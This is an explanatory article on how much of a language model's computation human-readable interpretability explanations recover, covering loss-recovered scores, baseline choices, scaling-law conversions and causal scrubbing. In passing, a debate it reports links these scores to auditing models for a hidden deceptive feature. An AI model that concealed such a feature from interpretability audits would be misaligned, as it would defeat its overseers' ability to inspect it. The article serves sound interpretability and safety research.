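# How much of a language model's computation human-readable explanations recover, and why the measured fraction is near zero

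## What it means to recover a model's computation

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by matching its internal parts to steps a person can follow. Much of this work studies large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in such a model until it predicts text well, so there is no human-written source code that describes how it does this. Researchers have proposed many explanations of what particular parts do. One way to test an explanation is to replace the part with it, run the network, and measure how much worse the predictions become. A complete explanation would leave them as good as before. For language models, explanations in plain words have so far done very badly on this test.

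### Next-token prediction and ablation

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, give the example of "Harvard", which is one token when a space precedes it and two, "Har" and "vard", when none does. From a sequence of tokens the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as a prediction of which one comes next. The loss on that prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. The loss on a text is the average over its $N$ positions:

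$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

This quantity is called the cross-entropy loss, and it is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. Lower is better: the loss is 0 nats when the model is certain of the right token, 0.69 when it gives that token a probability of one half, and 4.6 when it gives it a probability of one in a hundred. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports a loss of 3.19 nats per token on its test prompts for Pythia 160M, a small public model with 160 million parameters. That corresponds to a typical probability of about 4% for the right token, the same uncertainty as a choice among about 24 equally likely tokens.

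Models of this kind are transformers: stacks of layers, each with two sorts of component. Attention heads move information between token positions. Feedforward blocks, also called MLPs, work on each position separately and hold about two thirds of the parameters. Every component takes its input from a running total, the residual stream, and adds its output back to that total. If one leaves attention aside, a feedforward block changes the residual stream $h$ at one position like this:

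$$h_{\text{new}} = h + W_{\text{proj}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{fc}}\,\gamma(h) + b_{\text{fc}}\big) + b_{\text{proj}}$$

Here $\gamma$ rescales the vector, the matrix $W_{\text{fc}}$ turns it into a longer list of numbers, and $\sigma$ moves most of the negative entries close to zero. The matrix $W_{\text{proj}}$ then converts the list back into a vector of the original size. Each entry in the list after $\sigma$ belongs to one neuron, and its value is that neuron's activation. "Activation" can also mean a whole vector of such values, including the residual stream. Activations change with every token, unlike the matrices, which are fixed after training.

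The basic test of whether a part of a model matters is ablation. A researcher runs the model on text, replaces the part's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, and measures how much the loss rises. The replacement can be zero (zero ablation), the part's average activation (mean ablation), or its activation on some other input (resampling ablation), and the measured rise depends on which is used. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) disabled randomly chosen attention neurons in OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B, a tenth of them at a time, and found that zero and mean ablation did similar damage, while random resampling did by far the most. So the loss after an ablation partly reflects the removal of information and partly the disturbance that the substitute value causes later in the model.

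### Superposition and latents

Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so writing down what each neuron responds to is not enough to explain the model. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features of text than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, with the combinations overlapping. Gurnee and colleagues found a case in a real model, where three neurons in one early layer each respond to "social security" and many other phrases, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. To find such combinations,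 researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds an activation vector from a few active units out of a large dictionary. Each unit is called a latent, and the hope is that it stands for a single concept. Bricken and colleagues started from 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents.

Bricken and colleagues tried to train a language model whose neurons each had one meaning, which would be simpler than decomposing a model after training. They gave up because training on next-token loss can favour neurons with mixed meanings. For example, suppose four equally common situations, A to D, are each followed by a different token, and a model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for a loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$ nats.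 If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. Training therefore favours the neuron with a mixed meaning, even though this example has no superposition. The remaining option is to decompose the model after training.

### Circuit, decomposition, description

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into decomposing it into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. Reports of progress often conflate three claims that need different evidence.

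A circuit claim is that certain heads, neurons or latents produce some behaviour. The evidence is that the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated and fails when those components are ablated. A decomposition claim is that a few latents at a time are enough to rebuild a layer's activations. The evidence is that the model still predicts well when the rebuilt vector replaces the original. A description claim puts into words what text activates a part of the model, such as a latent, and what effect that part has. Testing it requires predicting the part's activations from the description.

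Only the last of these puts anything into human terms. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue published by Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), a sceptic and a defender of the field agreed that a small set of relevant components is not an explanation until somebody says what the components and their connections mean.

A neuron that is active on French text shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. Gurnee and colleagues searched Pythia models of several sizes for single neurons whose activation distinguishes French from other languages, and found them. When they fixed one at zero throughout in the model with 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons, the loss on French sequences rose by 8% on average, while other text was nearly unaffected. (In the model with 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons, the same operation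 raised the loss by 0.2%.) So the neuron matters for French, and a circuit claim about it would be sound. If a sparse autoencoder also contained a latent that copied this neuron's activation exactly, replacing the neuron with the latent would change nothing, and the decomposition claim would be sound as well.

Neither result depends on the word "French". The description "active on French text" is partly wrong, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, because the neuron is also active on French names and other tokens strongly associated with France in text that is not French. They add that ruling out other, very rare triggers is nearly impossible, since random samples of text would not contain them.

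The sceptical side of the dialogue also raised a harder objection, that the neuron might do something nobody can explain but do it only on French text. The model has several neurons of this kind, and they are unlikely to all do the same job, so each probably does something narrower than its label. A person who knew only the label would have to guess much the same activation for every French word. On this view, the difference between that guess and the true activations holds much of what the neuron contributes to prediction. The objection was a conjecture about this neuron rather than a measurement, although its proponent could cite Bricken and colleagues' finding that latents in larger dictionaries split into more specific ones. Nanda, a co-author of the neuron study, largely accepted the objection. He said that the study had not tried hard to establish that the neuron was active only on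 French, and that he had used the neuron as an example of more structure than a random network would have. The neuron is convincing evidence of structure, but it is not a measure of how much of the model's processing of French a person now understands.

### From microscope AI to explanations that run

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) is Evan Hubinger's own interpretation of the beliefs of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. It describes a more ambitious goal than labelling neurons, called "microscope AI". Instead of building an AI system that acts in the world, developers would train a network only to predict data, then study its internals to find out what it had learned. People would then act on that knowledge themselves. Olah's example, as Hubinger reports it, is Google Translate. People ordinarily use it to get translations, but a microscope would give them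 access to all the linguistic knowledge inside it. In Hubinger's account, Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with agents and put more weight on auditing models for faults before release.

Both uses depend on very strong interpretability being possible, a belief that Hubinger presents as distinctive of Olah. The analogy is to reverse compilation. A compiler turns source code that programmers can read into machine instructions that they mostly cannot, and a reverse compiler would turn a network into readable code. The code might be as long as the entire Linux kernel, but it would be understandable and faithful to the network, whereas some methods only approximate what a network does in particular cases. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compared a neuron, or a combination of neurons that represents a feature, to a variable in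 a program.

Source code can be run, unlike notes about a program. A faithful readable version of a network can also be run, and it should predict text about as well as the network does, as measured by the loss. Bricken and colleagues included a version of this requirement in their criteria for a good decomposition. A person should be able to interpret both when each feature is active and what it does downstream, and the features together should account for a significant portion of what the layer does, again measured by the loss. One participant in the 2023 dialogue wanted the same standard for human-comprehensible explanations of an entire model. Paulo and Belrose, who cite microscope AI as a forerunner, then ran this test on one layer using written descriptions.

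### How little, and of what

Descriptions that a person can read have recovered almost none of the computation that whole language models perform on ordinary text. Each qualifier in this claim is necessary.

"Whole language models" goes beyond the most direct test, in which Paulo and Belrose replaced a single feedforward block of Pythia 160M because they expected that replacing every block at once would make the model unusable. When one-sentence descriptions determined that block's output, the loss was about as high as when the output was set to zero. Extending this result to a whole model is an inference, though an easy one, since errors in several layers would probably do more damage than errors in one. "Ordinary text" means a broad sample of the kind of text the model was trained on, not a narrow task with a few fixed sentence patterns, where explanations can do much better. "Descriptions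 that a person can read" excludes unlabeled sparse latents, which preserve far more of the model's performance. "Almost nothing" is relative to a baseline, here the model with the block's output set to zero, and a different baseline would give a different number.

Language models have written most of these human-readable descriptions. Paulo and Belrose had a model look at passages where a latent was active and summarise the pattern in a sentence. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) follows a standard protocol in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes the description from passages with the activating token marked. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to describe their own features. They found that a model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it, even when the other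 model was considerably more capable. The poor scores therefore apply to short sentences produced in bulk. A human expert who wrote a page on each latent might do better, but testing this on a dictionary of tens of thousands of latents would be very expensive.

One recent result looks like a counterexample. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation vector into a few snippets of English and a second copy to turn the English back into the vector. On three of Anthropic's Claude models, the reconstructed vectors recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations, where always guessing the average vector would score 0%. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports 70% for a separately trained system on the open model Qwen.

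But the text describes only one vector, at one layer and one token, and the network that writes it takes that vector as input. The network has to write a new text for the next token. The text doesn't describe any part of the model in a way that would let someone predict that part's activation on new text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the method gives no insight into the algorithms a model implements. Variance explained also measures how close two vectors are, and replacing a vector with a close one can still change the next-token loss.

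A description can also be wrong and still score well. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) imagine a description with two clauses. One names the vocabulary that triggers the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". The other gives the state a purpose: the model has decided to break bad news gently. The vocabulary clause may be enough for the second network to reconstruct the vector, in which case the purpose clause could be false or missing without lowering the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. However, they tested claims about the input text, and they caution that the result does not carry over to claims about the model's processing.

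They also have causal evidence. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a half-finished couplet, and steered the model along the difference between the two reconstructed vectors, the rhyme changed in about half the attempts. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits identify a state that influences the output. Only the intervention can show whether the state plays the role that the words assign to it. The reconstruction score would have been just as high for a false description that led to the same vector. In the terms used above, a natural language autoencoder is a decomposition whose code is in English.

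## How a loss becomes a fraction, and how the baseline changes it

An experiment that replaces part of a language model with an explanation ends in a loss, for example 3.0 nats per token. That figure is hard to judge on its own, because it also depends on how predictable the text is and how good the original model was. Researchers therefore compare it with two other losses on the same text and report a fraction called loss recovered:

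$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{modified}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

The original loss comes from the untouched model, and the modified loss comes from the model with the explanation in place. The baseline loss comes from a prediction that uses nothing the explanation is supposed to capture, such as the model's prediction after ablation. An explanation scores 100% if the model predicts as well as before and 0% if it predicts no better than the baseline.

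Take a model with an original loss of 2.0 and a baseline loss of 13. If an explanation leaves the loss at 3.0, it recovers 10 of the 11 nats and scores 91%. If it leaves the loss at 2.1, it scores 99%. Rearranging the formula gives the loss that the explanation adds:

$$L_{\text{modified}} - L_{\text{original}} = (1 - \text{loss recovered}) \times (L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{original}})$$

If the baseline's loss is 11 nats higher than the original model's, each percentage point not recovered is 0.11 nats of added loss, compared with 0.01 nats if the gap is 1 nat. A reader who sees only the percentage can't tell how much worse the model became.

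### Choosing a baseline

Zero ablation gives very different baselines depending on what the researcher sets to zero. Setting the whole residual stream to zero halfway through a model wipes out everything the earlier layers computed, and the later layers then work on a vector unlike any they received in training. The resulting loss can be higher than that of a uniform guess, which is $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$ nats for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A model with a loss of 13, for example, is putting its probability on the wrong tokens. Setting the output of one feedforward block to zero does much less damage, because the residual stream still carries what the other layers add. Paulo and Belrose used this second baseline. The gap between their score of about zero and a score of 91% against a zeroed residual stream may therefore exaggerate the difference between the underlying losses.

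The score also depends on the kind of ablation used for the baseline. In the experiments on OPT and Mistral described above, random resampling raised the loss most. Using it as the baseline there would give the same explanation a higher score, because any given loss increase would be a smaller fraction of the larger gap.

*Causal scrubbing* tests explanations by swapping activations between inputs (resampling), and gives three reasons to prefer this to zero or mean ablation. First, zero and the mean may both lie far from any activation the component produces. Second, they can push the model's output up or down by accident. Third, a constant can hide a component's importance. Suppose a model normally relies on modules 1 and 2, but was trained with dropout (randomly switching off components during training) and learned to use module 3 when module 2 outputs zero. If we zero module 2, the model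 uses module 3 instead, the loss hardly changes, and module 2 appears to do nothing. Replacing module 2's activation with one from another input would raise the loss, because the model would use the wrong information.

Researchers can also get a baseline without ablating anything. *Causal scrubbing* shuffles the correct answers, so each of the model's predictions is scored against the answer to a randomly chosen input. This matches the method's least informative hypothesis, that the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs, so that hypothesis scores 0%. The resulting loss is higher than that of a calibrated guess. For example, suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, with both answers equally common, and always gives 99% to the right one. Its loss is 0.01 nats, or 2.31 with shuffled answers. Always giving each answer 50% would have a loss of only 0.69, and would therefore score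 70% against the shuffled baseline.

Simple statistical models of the text give a stricter baseline. A unigram model predicts each token from its overall frequency, and a bigram model predicts it from the previous token. Their losses don't depend on which part of the network a researcher replaced or how the network reacts to ablation. The table below scores the two explanations from the worked example against five baselines. The uniform baseline's loss follows from the vocabulary size, and the other baseline losses are illustrative round numbers.

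| Baseline | Baseline loss | Score at 3.0 nats | Score at 2.1 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream set to zero | 13 | 91% | 99% |
| Uniform guess over 50,000 tokens | 10.8 | 89% | 99% |
| Unigram statistics | 7.5 | 82% | 98% |
| Bigram statistics | 5.5 | 71% | 97% |
| One layer's output set to zero | 2.8 | −25% | 88% |

The explanation that leaves the loss at 3.0 could look nearly complete or worse than useless, depending only on the baseline used for comparison.

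An exchange in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* shows how much a score can depend on the measure. It concerned induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If "Mary Smith" appears early in a text, these heads make "Smith" more likely after a later "Mary". Buck Shlegeris, who took the sceptical side with Greenblatt, guessed that "they do induction" might be less than 1% of an explanation of these heads, by his preferred measure of how much of what is going on someone has explained. Nanda thought this was very low and asked whether Shlegeris meant replacing the heads with Python code that does strict induction and comparing the loss with mean ablation. Shlegeris said that this would score far higher, perhaps 10–20%, and Greenblatt thought that range was about right given their causal scrubbing results. These were estimates made in conversation,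 but they concerned the same hypothesis about the same heads.

### Scores below 0% and above 100%

The score can fall outside the range of 0 to 100%. It is negative when the explanation raises the loss more than the baseline does, as in the last row of the table. This happens easily when the baseline gap is small. A layer that contributes little on some text might have a baseline loss of 2.01, and an explanation that left the loss at 2.02 would then score −100%, although the model had barely changed. If ablating the part improves the model, the denominator is negative and the score is meaningless.

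A score above 100% means the modified model predicts better than the original. This can happen because the explanation leaves out something that hurts the model on the test data, or by chance. *Causal scrubbing* gives the example of a model that estimates a number and happens to give larger answers when one unimportant module is fixed at its average activation. This mean ablation improves the loss on data where the model usually guesses too low, but worsens it where the model usually guesses too high, which makes the module look important. *Causal scrubbing* uses the percentage as a convenient way to compare losses and attaches little meaning to it as a fraction.

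Even a score of 100% doesn't mean that the modified model makes the same predictions as the original, since it could do better on some tokens and worse on others. *Causal scrubbing* accepts this because comparing the outputs one by one would require researchers to explain every source of noise, including the arbitrary outputs of an untrained network.

### From nats to training compute

Even with a better baseline, the score counts every nat equally, although some are harder to gain than others. A model in training quickly cuts its loss by several nats as it learns which words are common and which follow one another, while a developer improving a good model may need many times more compute to cut the loss by another tenth of a nat. Greenblatt therefore proposed finding where the modified model's absolute loss lies on a curve of loss against training compute, which requires no ablation baseline.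 The resulting compute-equivalent fraction is the compute needed to train a model with that loss, divided by the compute used to train the original.

The best-known curve comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and named their final model Chinchilla. They fitted the loss of a model with $N$ parameters, trained on $D$ tokens, as

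$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

with $E = 1.69$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. The constant $E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and its training set become, because text is partly unpredictable. If a developer divides each compute budget $C$ between parameters and data in the best way, the formula reduces to

$$L(C) = E + k\,C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta} \approx 0.154$$

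and the constant $k$ cancels when one compares two models:

$$\frac{C_{\text{modified}}}{C_{\text{original}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{original}} - E}{L_{\text{modified}} - E}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

In the worked example, the original model's loss is 0.31 nats above the irreducible loss. The explanation that scored 91% leaves the loss at 3.0, which is 1.31 nats above. The ratio is 0.31/1.31, or 0.237, and raising it to the power 6.5 gives the fraction of compute recovered. The result is roughly one twelve-thousandth, meaning that a model trained with that fraction of the original compute could reach the same loss. For the explanation that scored 99%, the ratio is 0.31/0.41 and the fraction is 16%.

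The constants may not be accurate to two decimal places. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed data from one of the original paper's plots, refitted the same formula, and got an irreducible loss of 1.82 and exponents that make $\gamma$ about 0.178.

| Modified loss | Loss recovered (baseline 13) | Compute-equivalent, 2022 fit | Compute-equivalent, 2024 fit |
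|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 91% | 0.008% | 0.003% |
| 2.1 | 99% | 16% | 9% |

Most of the change from 16% to 9% comes from the irreducible loss. Switching only the irreducible loss to its 2024 value would lower the 16% to 6%, while switching only the exponent would raise it to 21%. The better the original model, the closer its loss is to the irreducible loss, and the more the fraction depends on the exact value used for the irreducible loss. So only the order of magnitude is informative here, not the difference between 9% and 16%.

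Returns to compute diminish under either fit. With the 2022 constants, a rise in loss from 4.5 to 5.0 nats is equivalent to cutting training compute to 34% of the original, while a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 is equivalent to cutting it to 0.2%. A linear score penalizes both rises equally if the baseline gap is the same, so a researcher working on a strong model can report a high percentage after losing the equivalent of nearly all its training compute.

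The method is harder to apply to a particular model than it looks. Hoffmann and colleagues' constants hold for their own mixture of text and way of splitting it into tokens. One model discussed below reaches a loss of 1.11 nats on simple children's stories, below the supposed floor of 1.69. The formula above also assumes that the developer divided compute optimally between model size and training data, but many developers deliberately train small models for longer than is optimal to make them cheaper to run. A careful conversion would require training a family of smaller models on the same data with the same tokenizer, which can cost far more than the interpretability experiment.

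*Dmitry's Koan*, an essay on precision in interpretability, suggests a substitute that needs no fitted curve. Developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, from random weights to the finished model. A researcher can pick a loss, find the checkpoint that has it, and repeat the interpretability experiment there. If a proposed circuit is already present in a checkpoint with a loss of 3.0, the model had learned it by that stage. According to the essay, the procedure is resource-intensive and many developers don't publish checkpoints. A mid-training checkpoint also usually has a higher loss than a model whose full training schedule was set for the same amount of compute, so checkpoints and the fitted curve will give somewhat different fractions.

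Neither method shows that a large model with a bad explanation inside it resembles a small model with the same loss. The large model might, for example, keep its rare factual knowledge but lose its grammar. The compute-equivalent fraction expresses the lost performance in terms of compute, so a value of 16% does not mean that a person has understood 16% of the model's mechanisms.

### How much word counts recover

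*Dmitry's Koan* uses n-gram models as its main example. These models predict the next token by looking up what followed the last few tokens in a large body of text. Counts of sequences up to three or four tokens long account for almost all of an 80-billion-parameter Llama model's improvement over the loss of a network with random weights. A personal computer can compile these counts without training a network. But an n-gram model still has a higher loss than GPT-1, or even than a much smaller transformer. *Dmitry's Koan* concludes that one can only interpret a network at a stated level of precision, and that at a coarse enough level a table of counts would qualify as an interpretation.

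In the worked example, too, a bigram table with a loss of 5.5 nats would score 68% against the baseline of 13 nats. With the 2022 scaling-law constants, its compute-equivalent fraction would be under one ten-millionth, although the scaling law is not reliable so far from the models it was fitted to.

Counts can also match a good share of a model's individual predictions. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a set of short children's stories that GPT-4 generated, and tried to reproduce its predictions with rules that look up contexts in the training data. For each recent token, a rule either keeps it, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard. For example, after "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed exactly those words, and another counts what followed "the", any token, and "dog". With up to seven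 tokens of context, there are 378 distinct rules.

For each prediction, Nguyen chose the rule whose probabilities came closest to the model's, then checked whether the rule and the model ranked the same token first. They did for 78% of about 22,000 tokens from unseen stories, or 79% with a different measure of closeness, and for 68% of tokens from Wikipedia. In one story, both the model and the chosen rule predicted "play" after "Roxy loved to", where the actual next word was "climb".

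This measure, called top-1 agreement, makes the rules look better than loss recovered would. It ignores every probability except the highest. Many of Nguyen's rules give most tokens a probability of exactly zero, and if the next token in the text is one of them, the loss is infinite. Nguyen also used the model's own answer to choose each rule, so the rules can't be run in place of the model. He therefore calls them descriptions and reserves "explanation" for an account that predicts in advance which rule will fit. When he instead used one fixed procedure, which looks up the longest recent sequence that occurs in the training data, agreement was 56.7%, a fairer measure of what training-data counts can do on their own.

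Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, chose their formula before looking at any single prediction. They recorded the log-probabilities that 1,418 model checkpoints gave to tens of thousands of words in ordinary English sentences. The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters and included two non-transformer architectures. For each checkpoint, they fitted a linear regression to predict a word's log-probability from three quantities: its frequency, its probability given the previous four words, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. They scored the regression by $R^2$, the share of the variation in log-probability that it accounts for. Guessing the average log-probability every time would score 0.

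At its best, the regression accounted for 86 to 98% of the variation, depending on the model. After the first few dozen training steps (slightly more for the two smallest models), it always accounted for at least half. Here too, the measure isn't loss recovered. The researchers fitted the regression's weights to the model's own outputs, and the regression estimates the log-probability of one given word without producing a full set of probabilities that add up to one, so it couldn't stand in for the model either.

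The fit was best early in training, when word frequency had its strongest influence, and then dropped sharply. It ended lowest for the largest Pythia models, which had by then begun to beat the smaller ones on standard tests. Michaelov and colleagues infer that these models had come to use more complex cues. Nguyen similarly saw a model move towards rules with four or fewer tokens of context, and later away from them, within a single training run. Simple statistics mostly capture what every language model learns first. An explanation therefore has to score clearly higher than these statistics before its score is evidence of insight into a capable model.

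### The argument for 98 or 99%

A central dispute in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, from late 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, was how large that margin must be. Shlegeris pointed out that GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, already covers most of the distance from the mean-ablation loss to GPT-4's loss. A perfect explanation of GPT-2 small would therefore score well as an explanation of GPT-4 while omitting every ability that distinguishes the two.

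Greenblatt estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance on web text, measured from a unigram or bigram baseline, leaves a model no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. He wanted explanations that recover about 99%, because the dangerous abilities of a future model are likely to be ones that weaker models lack, and an explanation that recovers 90% might cover only the harmless ones. He called his figures a rough estimate and said he should double-check them. They are plausible given the worked example, where a score of 98% against a unigram baseline of 7.5 leaves the loss at 2.11, which corresponds to a model trained with about 14% of the compute.

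Nanda called the point compelling but disputed what the missing 2% consists of. He thought GPT-4 gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being slightly better everywhere, and that most of the safety-relevant difference lies in those few things. He cited a paper on the quantization model of neural scaling. As he recalled, it found that larger models differ from smaller ones mainly in having more tokens with a loss near zero, though the models it studied were much smaller than GPT-3.5. An average difference of 0.11 nats could come from one token in fifty on which the better model saves 5.5 nats. If so, a researcher could look for those tokens and explain them without accounting for 99% of everything else.

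This reply weakens the demand for 99% but doesn't show that the average score is useful. Greenblatt had already granted that an explanation scoring below 98% might include some of what is special to GPT-4. He objected that nobody could tell from the score whether it did. If the important differences are in a few places, researchers have to measure those places directly instead of relying on loss recovered on general web text.

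Nanda also suspected that some of the missing performance comes from clumsy ablation. Substituting an average or random activation can change the scale of later computations or disrupt the balance between two heads that normally cancel each other. Shlegeris saw no reason to blame the ablation when the explanation might be wrong. Greenblatt was open in principle to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, which might remove some of the disturbance. Nanda accepted that listing all of a model's features to rule out a deceptive one would require an even higher bar, something like 99.9%, and he was pessimistic about that plan.

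Existing results were far below any of these thresholds. Nanda's best example of an explanation that holds across ordinary text was of a single attention head in GPT-2 small, which lowers the probability of repeating earlier words. The explanation recovered 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific version recovered 30 to 40%. Shlegeris replied that the standard might need to be "many nines of reliability".

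Nanda suggested measuring how much of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 an explanation covers. Shlegeris answered that this only rescales the old score and doesn't settle how high the score must be. He is right about the arithmetic, but the rescaling makes failure visible. In the worked example, the explanation that scored 98% against unigram statistics would score 0% if the baseline were a weaker model with a loss of 2.11.

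Shlegeris preferred to test explanations on tasks where a large model is much better than a small one. Researchers would extract an explanation from the large model, add it to the small one, and see whether the small model then got 80% of the way to the large one's performance. Greenblatt had a similar idea for APPS, a set of programming problems. By his figures, GPT-4 solved 50% of the interview-level problems and GPT-3.5 solved 20%, so an explanation of GPT-4 that still solved 40% would have to contain something GPT-3.5 lacked. He expected finding such an explanation to be about as hard as reaching 98% on web text, because solving these problems uses so much of the model.

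## Testing a hypothesis by swapping activations between inputs

Scoring an explanation by loss requires running a modified model. If the explanation is a program, such as code that does strict induction, building that model is simple because the program's output can replace the component's. Most hypotheses about circuits are less specific. A researcher might believe that an attention head passes on whether a sentence is in the past tense, without knowing which vector the head produces for the past tense, and so have no output to substitute. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published in 2022, uses activations from other inputs instead. If the head conveys only tense, its activation on one past-tense sentence should work equally well on any other.

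### From a hypothesis to a set of swaps

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues write a hypothesis as two graphs. One is the network's own computation, divided into whatever pieces suit the hypothesis. The other is the interpretation, a smaller graph whose nodes compute features of the input, such as whether it is in the past tense. A correspondence assigns each node of the interpretation to a piece of the network. Under the hypothesis, any piece without a corresponding node is irrelevant to the behaviour being explained.

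The following example adapts one of theirs. A network receives three numbers from 0 to 9 and predicts whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. Parts A, B and C each read all three numbers, and part D combines their outputs into a prediction. The hypothesis has three nodes: A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents whether the second is, and D represents whether either is. C has no counterpart. For the reference input (5, 6, 7), where the right answer is yes, the test goes like this:

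1. Under the hypothesis, D's activation means the same thing on every input where the answer is yes. Draw such an input at random, say (1, 9, 2).
2. In (1, 9, 2) the first number is not greater than 3, so for A, draw another input where it is not: (2, 0, 8). The second number is greater than 3, so for B, draw another input where it is: (3, 5, 5).
3. A should depend only on the first number. Keep the 2 and take the other numbers from a random input, so that A runs on (2, 7, 6). In the same way, B keeps its 5 and runs on (8, 5, 1).
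4. C should not matter, so run it on an unrelated input, such as (0, 0, 4).
5. Run D on these three activations and compute the loss of its prediction against the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

The network never runs on (5, 6, 7) itself. Repeating this for many reference inputs and averaging the losses gives the scrubbed loss, which should equal the original loss if the hypothesis is true. If B actually responds to the sum of the second and third numbers, step 3 often produces an activation with the wrong meaning, and the loss rises.

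The hypothesis determines nearly all of the ablation, so a researcher has little room to pick one that disrupts the model less. Chan and colleagues prove that the procedure scrambles the inputs as much as possible while still giving every node of the interpretation its usual combinations of values. The researcher still chooses whether to run several irrelevant parts on the same random input or each on a separate one.

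Chan and colleagues have a more basic reason for resampling than their objections to zero and mean ablation. When people say that part of a network doesn't matter, they usually mean that its activation carries no information relevant to the task. Later parts may still rely on the activation's usual size and variability, so substituting enormous numbers would break almost any network, even where the activation carries no such information. An activation from a random input keeps the usual size and variability and loses only the connection to the right answer.

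### A bracket checker that did worse than a constant guess

Chan and colleagues tried the method on a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer, which they had trained to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced string has as many opening as closing brackets, and the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones at any point when the string is read from the right. On randomly generated strings, 26% of them balanced, the model had 99.99% accuracy and a loss of 0.0003 nats. Shuffling the answers raised the loss to 4.30 nats, which served as the baseline.

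Chan and colleagues first hypothesized that only three heads contribute directly to the final decision, with two passing on whether the counts are equal and one passing on the result of the nesting test. This hypothesis scored 88%. Earlier inspection had suggested that the two counting heads also check whether the string starts with an opening bracket, and adding this to the hypothesis raised the score to 93%. They point out that they would not have noticed the omission from the 88% score alone, because the counting test gives the same result with and without the bracket check on most strings.

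They then made the hypothesis more specific by stating where the three heads get their information. At each position, a head in the first layer computes the share of opening brackets from there to the end of the string, and the feedforward blocks turn that share into test results. The score fell with each addition, and the hypothesis that combined them recovered 72%, with a loss of 1.22.

That loss is higher than the loss of a model that ignores its input and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26%. Such a model has a loss of 0.573 nats, which would score 87% on the same scale. The last column of this table shows the scores recomputed with this constant guess as the baseline.

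| Hypothesis | Loss | Score against shuffled answers | Score against a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads, equal-count and nesting tests | 0.52 | 88% | 9% |
| The same, plus a check of the opening bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| Also how the counting heads get their input | 0.53 | 88% | 8% |
| Instead, how the nesting head gets its input | 0.68 | 84% | −19% |
| Both of these | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

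The standard errors on these losses are 0.03 to 0.07 nats, so the scores of 8% and 9% may not differ from zero.

One of the researchers pointed out the comparison after publication and defended the result. The original model is extremely confident, and swapping its activations preserves that confidence, so each wrong answer adds far more to the loss than a hedged guess would. The researcher expected that rescaling the scrubbed model's confidence would bring its loss well below that of the constant guess. Nobody had tested this, but the scrubbed model was right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. So the hypothesis does capture something about how the model decides, though "72% of the loss recovered" suggests a much larger improvement than eight percentage points of accuracy over a constant answer.

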